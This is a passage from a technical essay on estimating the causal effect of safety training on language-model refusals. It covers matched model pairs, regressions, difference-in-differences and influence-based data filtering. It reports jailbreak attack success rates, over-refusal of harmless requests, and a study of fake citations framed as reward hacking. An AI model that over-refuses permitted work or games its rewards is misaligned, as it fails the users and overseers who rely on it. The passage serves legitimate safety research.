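| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 ± 1.2 |
| XSTest | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 ± 1.2 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 ± 0.9 |

After SFT, the web branch refused 89.5% of the requests and the safety branch 88.2%, so someone who tested them at that point would have considered them interchangeable. The same DPO then left them about 7 points apart, at roughly 57% and 64%. A ceiling effect can't explain this gap, because the two branches started DPO at almost the same rate.

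The position of the safety text mattered as well as its content. Lu and colleagues trained two further branches on the same safety and web text in opposite orders. Erosion on XSTest was 34.8 points with the safety text last and 50.7 points with it first. The writing about norms contained more refusal phrases than the safety text but gave no consistent protection, so the protection probably doesn't come from copying such phrases. Safety content may not be necessary either, because the branch with synthetic educational text did not differ significantly from the safety branch after DPO.

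The effect also appeared with reinforcement learning on a task unrelated to safety, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both branches reached 59% accuracy, but the web branch lost 16.9 points of refusal and the safety branch lost 6.1. On Pythia 1B, a model from another family, the safety text reduced erosion under DPO from 25.3 to 10.5 points.

The seeds (42, 43 and 44) cover SFT, DPO and testing, but not the last portion of pretraining, so the standard deviations do not include chance differences between runs of that portion. Such differences could change the size of the effect, but the Pythia result and the test of order make it unlikely that they explain all of it.

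It is also doubtful that the safety branch was safer in a useful sense. It also refused harmless requests more often, and a grading model's scores showed at most a weak difference in how harmful the two branches' answers were. So the safety text seems to have preserved a general tendency to refuse.

The protection shrank as the 500 million tokens became a smaller share of pretraining. It was 9.1 points when they amounted to about 1% of the earlier training, 3.0 at 0.1% and 0.5 at 0.0125%. The 9.1-point result comes from a version of the test that kept the overlapping prompts. The 3.0-point result has a standard deviation of 4.5 across seeds, so the true effect could easily be zero.

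### How far a result carries to other bases

If training data directly targets a behavior and has a large effect on it, the same data will probably shift that behavior in the same direction on another base model. *Refuse without Refusal* supports this with four pretrained models, each trained on the same 1,024 Alpaca examples and 256 safety examples. One version of the safety answers opened with a refusal and then gave a reason, while the other gave only the reason. The table shows the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts that each model answered properly.

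| Base | Refusal and reason | Reason only | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39 | 71 | +32 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 49 | 75 | +26 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44 | 68 | +24 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37 | 65 | +28 |

Dropping the refusal sentence helped all four models by a similar amount, and the 8-point spread between the largest and smallest change could be due to chance. The models complied with at most 6% of plainly harmful requests in either version, so that part of the test was unlikely to reveal an interaction.

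Small effects are less reliable. Removing the reason and keeping only the refusal sentence raised the score by 6 to 9 points on three of the bases and lowered it by 6 on Qwen. A test on only one base could have shown either an increase or a decrease.

The same training may change two base models in the same direction but by different amounts. After training with one recipe from *Safety for Whom?*, a Qwen model and an R1 model both refused more political requests than before, but the Qwen model refused 83.4% and the R1 model 56.0%. Harada and colleagues similarly found that the overall pattern of capability gains was alike across base models, but the relationships between training datasets were highly model-specific. Two datasets that complemented each other on one base model could conflict on another.

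A matched pair on one base model is therefore good evidence that a safety step can have a large effect on another base, but weak evidence of how large the effect will be. It provides little evidence about side effects such as over-refusal, which depend on what the starting model already does. Testing the new base first shows how much its behavior could change, but measuring the effect requires a matched pair on that base.

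### When two "base" releases are different bases

Developers often publish several base models under one family name, such as different sizes, checkpoints from before and after midtraining, and versions trained further on long documents or another language. Fine-tunes of two such releases are not strictly siblings. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, about 1.7% of the amount used before it, which is a larger share than the 1% that changed how well OLMo 2's refusals held up. Only a small part of Olmo 3's midtraining data concerns safety, so the effect on refusals may be much smaller, but it isn't safe to assume it is zero.

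Related base models can still respond similarly to the same fine-tuning in some ways. Harada and colleagues fine-tuned a set of models that included Chinese and Japanese versions of Llama 3 and Mistral, which other developers had made by continuing the pretraining. The capability gains were highly correlated within each family. But this doesn't guarantee similar refusals. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* reports that two copies of a model with different post-training seeds shared the same best attack template, out of 91, in 67% of pairs. With different pretraining seeds, this fell to 27%, even though the pretraining data was the same.

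If two fine-tunes started from different weights, that difference is another confound, and separating its effect from that of safety training requires a crossed design.

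## What can be inferred when no matched pair exists?

Most people who compare sibling models didn't train them and can't afford to retrain them. An outside researcher usually has some published assistants, incomplete documentation and, with luck, the training data. The researcher has to use other models to estimate how a model would have behaved without its safety step, even though those models differ from it in more than that step.

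Without a matched pair, the effect of safety training can be inferred only if it is identifiable. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) defines an effect as identifiable if the data and a set of stated assumptions determine it uniquely. If they don't, more data won't help. For example, if the only available grader favors long answers, grading more answers gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

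### Comparing many siblings at once

A single pair of siblings may differ in dozens of ways. Across hundreds of public fine-tunes, some of these differences average out, but pooling models with different bases creates a new problem. The base affects the refusal rate, and developers may add safety data more often on some bases than on others. These invented results show what can happen:

| Base | With safety data | Without safety data | Difference in points |
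|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 models, 80% refused | 2 models, 60% refused | 20 |
| Q | 2 models, 50% refused | 8 models, 30% refused | 20 |
| Both together | 10 models, 74% refused | 10 models, 36% refused | 38 |

Safety data goes with 20 more points of refusal on each base, but the pooled difference is 38 points because most of the models with safety data use base P. A regression with a separate intercept for each base avoids this mistake:

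Rᵢ = α(bᵢ) + β sᵢ + γ xᵢ + eᵢ

Rᵢ is the refusal rate of model i, and α(bᵢ) is the intercept for its base model. The variable sᵢ is 1 if the model's fine-tuning included safety data and 0 if not. Any other measured feature, such as the number of instruction examples, is xᵢ, and eᵢ is the unexplained remainder. The intercept absorbs everything the fine-tunes of one base share, so β depends only on comparisons between siblings. In the example, β is 20 points.

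If the effect differs between bases, β is a weighted average of the effects for each base. Without other features in the regression, a base with n fine-tunes, a share p of them with safety data, gets a weight proportional to n p (1 − p). A base with 100 fine-tunes that all had safety data therefore contributes nothing. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) avoids commercial models in its main tests for a similar reason. None has a public base version, so the effect of post-training can't be separated from the identity of the model. The study instead uses Tülu 3 8B, Tülu 3 70B and OLMo 2 13B, with checkpoints from the base model and three later stages for each.

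Adjusting for measured features can change a result a lot. *RAW* (2026), a study of whether users come back after a chatbot refuses a request, found a raw gap of 21 percentage points between refused and other users of Koala 13B, which fell to 3 points after adjustment. Adjustment made much less difference for several versions of GPT-4.

### What the regression can't remove

The intercepts don't help with differences between siblings that nobody has recorded. A developer who takes the trouble to add safety data may also choose better instruction data, and that data may itself raise the refusal rate. Let κ be the effect of careful instruction data on refusals, and δ the difference in how common such data is between siblings with and without safety data. The regression then estimates

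β + κδ

Suppose careful instruction data adds 15 points, and 70% of the models with safety data have it, compared with 30% of the others. The bias is 15 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 6 points, so the regression gives 26 instead of the true effect of 20. With a thousand more models of the same kind, it would still give 26, with a smaller margin of error.

Frauen and colleagues recommend using sensitivity analysis in such cases to estimate how strong a hidden confound would have to be to change the conclusion. If δ is 0.4, careful instruction data would have to add 65 points by itself to explain the whole estimate of 26. An effect that large is hard to believe, so safety data probably has some effect, although several weaker confounds could together produce the same bias.

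The number of models can also be misleading, because merges, copies and models from the same developer aren't independent evidence. A researcher should group them when calculating the margin of error.

### A leaderboard analysis with the base model as a common cause

Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, analyzed the Open LLM Leaderboard, which lists the scores of 4,576 models on six capability benchmarks. They treat the base model as a common cause of all six scores. The leaderboard's base-model column often names another fine-tune, so they worked out the original base from model names, architectures and parameter counts, succeeding for 3,360 models.

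They estimated the average effect of fine-tuning by comparing fine-tuned models with pretrained ones, adjusting for the logarithm of pretraining compute. They also fitted an S-shaped curve of score against compute, with a constant added for fine-tuned models. The table gives both estimates in benchmark points.

| Benchmark | Adjusted average effect | Constant in the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (IFEval) | +13.9 | +12.8 |
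| Hard math (MATH Level 5) | +3.7 | +0.7 |
| Multistep reasoning (MUSR) | +1.6 | +1.7 |
| Varied reasoning (BBH) | −0.9 | −1.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | −4.4 | −4.1 |

Both methods show a large gain in instruction following, but the gain in math depends heavily on the method. Agreement between the two columns isn't strong evidence that either is unbiased, since both adjust only for compute. Compute is a crude substitute for knowing which base model was used. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B are similar in size, but before fine-tuning, Llama scored 5% on the math benchmark and Qwen scored 23%.

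Jin and colleagues warn that the estimates are causal only if developers applied the same mix of fine-tuning methods to every base model, and doubt that they did. If people who want a math model tend to choose Qwen because it responds well to math training, Qwen's larger gain partly reflects that choice. Estimates for safety data could have the same problem if developers of cautious commercial assistants prefer certain base models.

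An average can also hide large differences between base models. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned four base models directly on IFEval prompts with answers from GPT-4. IFEval scores rose by 38 points for Llama 3 8B, 17 for Qwen2.5 7B, 19 for Qwen2.5 14B and 47 for Gemma 2 9B, while no other benchmark moved by more than 5 points. These gains overstate how much the models improved at following instructions in general, because they trained on the test prompts, but they show that the same dataset can have very different effects on different base models.

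The leaderboard analysis measures the effect of all fine-tuning on capabilities. A similar analysis of safety training would need refusal rates for hundreds of models and a reliable record of which ones were trained on safety data. Model pages often don't provide that record.

### Difference-in-differences

With only two siblings, a researcher can try to estimate the confounds from a second behavior. The idea is to find something that safety training shouldn't affect but that the siblings' other differences do, and subtract the gap in that behavior from the gap in refusals. Let Y(A, H) be the rate at which sibling A refuses harmful requests and Y(A, C) its rate on the comparison behavior. The estimate is

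D = [Y(A, H) − Y(B, H)] − [Y(A, C) − Y(B, C)]

To see when this works, suppose only A had a safety step. Let E(H) and E(C) be the effects of that step on the two behaviors, and G(H) and G(C) the gaps that would exist without it. Then

D = E(H) − E(C) + G(H) − G(C)

D equals the effect on harmful requests, E(H), if the safety step doesn't change the comparison behavior and the other differences between the siblings shift both behaviors equally. In the first section's invented example, A's refusal rate was 50 points higher than B's, with 23 points due to the safety step and 27 to the other differences. D is correctly 23 if the comparison behavior also differs by 27 points, but 40 if it differs by only 10.

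In economics and medicine, difference-in-differences usually compares two groups before and after a change. For siblings, this achieves nothing. Both start from the same base model, so subtracting its score from each leaves the original gap:

[Y(A) − Y(base)] − [Y(B) − Y(base)] = Y(A) − Y(B)

Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones are an unreliable comparison behavior despite their similar wording, because safety training often changes over-refusal too, so E(C) isn't zero. The Arabic fine-tuning experiment by Zbib and colleagues compared each model with itself before and after the same training, so differences between siblings could not affect the result. Llama's refusals rose by about 17 points on harmful prompts and 24 on harmless ones. This makes D about −8, which wrongly suggests that the training made Llama less likely to refuse harmful requests. Fanar's refusals rose by 12 points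 on harmful prompts and fell by 16 on harmless ones, so D is about +28, more than twice the actual change on harmful prompts.

Such a difference is a useful measure of how well a model separates harmful from harmless requests, but it doesn't measure the effect of safety training on responses to harmful requests.

A better candidate might be requests that an assistant can't fulfill, such as questions about unknowable facts. Instruction data copied from a cautious assistant could increase refusals of both these requests and harmful ones. But safety training can also affect how a model handles unanswerable requests. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports on models trained in sequence to refuse for lack of knowledge and for safety. When safety training came first, the models refused many harmful requests but lost a lot of general capability and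 gave fewer correct answers to knowledge questions. The opposite order did much less damage. Tülu 3's safety data also includes non-compliance examples unrelated to harm, which is another reason to expect E(C) to differ from zero.

Math accuracy has the opposite problem. Tülu 3's safety data barely changed it, but there is no reason to expect better instruction data to raise math accuracy and refusals by the same number of points. Safety training is more likely to change a behavior the more closely it resembles refusing harmful requests, but less similar behaviors provide less information about the confounds.

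One can test part of the assumption on siblings that both lack a safety step. If their gaps on harmful requests and on the comparison behavior usually match, the method is more credible for other siblings of that base model. The estimate D, the difference between the two gaps, is noisier than a single gap. If chance differences between training runs have a standard deviation of 3 points on each behavior and are independent, the standard deviation of D is 3√2, or about 4.2 points.

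### Tracing a behavior to training examples

When a developer has published the training data, a researcher can ask which examples pushed the model toward a behavior. Training on an example z moves the weights a small step of size η against the gradient of its loss, ∇L(z). The loss on some other answer z′ then changes by approximately

−η ∇L(z′) · ∇L(z)

If the loss gradients for training example z and answer z′ point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and training on z lowers the loss on z′, making that answer more likely. With harmful answers as z′, one can rank the whole training set by how much each example raises their likelihood. This ranking can identify examples that contribute to harmful answers without looking harmful themselves.

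Influence functions refine this by estimating how the fully trained model would change if z had slightly more weight in training:

I(z, z′) = −∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how quickly the gradient changes as the model's weights change. A negative value of I means that giving z more weight in training would lower the loss on z′. For a model with 7 billion weights, H has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

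Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, used such an approximation to study how preference training affects trustworthiness. They trained three Pythia models (1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters) and Llama 7B on about 100,000 examples from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. They first ran SFT on the preferred answers, then ran PPO and DPO separately from that checkpoint. The changes below are relative to the score before any of this training, averaged over the four models and both methods.

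| Measure | Overall change | When most of it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic text | Negligible | Slight rise in SFT, then a fall in PPO or DPO |
| Agreement with stereotypes | Up 150% | SFT |
| Recognizing morally wrong actions | 31% better | SFT, with further gains in PPO and DPO |
| Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Down 25% | SFT |
| Revealing private information | Up 12% | PPO and DPO |

A toxicity detector flagged 5.7% of the preferred answers and 8.6% of the rejected ones, so SFT plausibly taught the models some toxic language, which the comparison of pairs then discouraged. For stereotypes, Li and colleagues suggest that examples of helpfulness made the models more inclined to agree with users. Part of the increase may also come from the models learning to answer yes or no, because the measure counts only clear agreement and a base model may give neither answer.

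They then calculated influence scores for every stage, using the models' own answers before and after the stage as targets, and that stage's loss. For PPO, they used the reward model's loss, so those scores measure what shaped the reward and only indirectly what shaped the assistant. They rescaled the scores to between −1 and 1, where a positive average means that training examples pushed toward the observed change on average.

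Li and colleagues consider the scores credible because they broadly match the observed changes and because examples the researchers chose as probably detrimental mostly got the scores they expected. This support is fairly weak, since the observed change is part of the calculation, which makes some agreement unsurprising, and the researchers picked the examples themselves. They also justify the approximation by describing the losses as convex, but a neural network's loss isn't convex in its weights. A stronger test is to remove the high-scoring examples, retrain the model and see whether the behavior changes.

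### Retraining without the flagged examples

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Tülu 3's SFT data. They used the last four layers of a small model, Qwen3 0.6B, to calculate a gradient for each of the 939,343 examples, then compressed the gradients. This took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. They scored each example by how well its gradient matched those of 43,469 unsafe answers from the SafeRLHF dataset, and removed the highest-scoring 20%.

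For comparison, they removed a random 20%, which keeps the amount of data equal. They trained four models on each version with three seeds and tested them with two automated attacks for getting around refusals, one using a single prompt and one using a longer conversation. The table gives the percentage of harmful goals for which the attack succeeded, with standard errors for the two filtered versions.

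| Model and attack | All data | Random 20% removed | Flagged 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, single prompt | 47.7 | 52.0 ± 2.1 | 37.0 ± 1.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, single prompt | 38.0 | 40.0 ± 0.6 | 30.3 ± 0.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B, single prompt | 48.3 | 48.0 ± 1.0 | 41.3 ± 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, single prompt | 11.7 | 9.7 ± 0.7 | 7.0 ± 0.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, conversation | 43.0 | 41.7 ± 2.7 | 36.3 ± 1.2 |
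| Llama 3.2 1B, conversation | 42.7 | 43.3 ± 2.0 | 39.7 ± 0.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B, conversation | 47.0 | 46.0 ± 0.6 | 43.3 ± 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, conversation | 41.7 | 43.7 ± 1.2 | 37.7 ± 2.3 |

Removing the flagged examples worked better than random removal in all eight comparisons. For single prompts, the difference ranged from 15 points for Qwen to less than 3 for Llama 3.1 8B. For conversations, it was between 3 and 6 points, or about two standard errors in each model. Three seeds are too few to be sure of any one of these smaller differences, but it would be surprising if all eight comparisons went the same way by chance.

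The flagged examples, as a group, made these models easier to attack. Most of them probably didn't look harmful, since removing the 20% that a language model rated least safe had little effect on the three smaller models. The scores from a 0.6-billion-parameter model were also useful for larger models from other families, so a researcher who can't retrain a large assistant may still be able to test an explanation on small ones.

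The experiment doesn't show which of the nearly 190,000 removed examples mattered, and individual scores can be very noisy. In a separate test, Reddy and colleagues compared the scores of 6,000 examples of insecure code with those of 6,000 similar examples of secure code. Training on the insecure examples is known to cause much broader misbehavior. A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model but only 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model, compared with 50% by chance.

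Reddy and colleagues looked for patterns in the examples the filter removed. Flagged math examples more often contained error messages from failed code, or simple arithmetic told as a story, and flagged coding examples were more often short, direct tasks. One possible explanation is that direct answers teach a habit of immediate compliance. Reddy and colleagues call these patterns suggestive and propose retraining with only the error-message examples removed, which would test one of the patterns.

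The filter removed about 40% of the examples from two safety datasets, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, twice its overall removal rate. It may have removed mainly WildJailbreak's helpful answers to harmless prompts. If so, the remaining safety data would contain a larger share of refusals, which might increase over-refusal. Over-refusal was 3 to 6 points higher than with random removal in three of the models but 5 points lower in Qwen3 1.7B. Someone who only counted safety examples would have expected the filtered dataset to produce less resistant models.

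If removing flagged examples changes nothing, they may still be able to cause the behavior, as in the Gemini experiments.

### From "associated with" to "caused by"

The wording of a claim should reflect what the comparison held fixed. The sentences in this table use invented numbers.

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| Gap between two published siblings | "A refuses 50 points more often than B on this test." |
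| Regression with an intercept for each base | "Among fine-tunes of the same base, safety data is associated with 26 more points of refusal." |
| Difference-in-differences | "If their other differences affect both behaviors equally, the gap is consistent with a safety effect of about 23 points." |
| Influence scores without retraining | "These examples are predicted to have contributed to the refusals." |
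| Retraining without flagged examples, compared with random removal | "Including these examples instead of a random set caused 10 more points of refusal in the models tested." |

"Consistent with" is appropriate when the evidence fits an explanation but doesn't exclude others. *RAW* uses it for the finding that refusals had no clear effect on whether users returned to the one pretraining-only model in its main comparison. This fits the idea that the effect comes with safety tuning, but one model can differ from the rest in many ways.

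A claim about the direction of an effect needs less evidence than a claim about its size. Yuan and colleagues report generally similar patterns in OpenAI's released models and its matched pair. Someone who had only the released models could therefore reasonably have said that the newer safety training was associated with safer answers, but not how much safer it made them.
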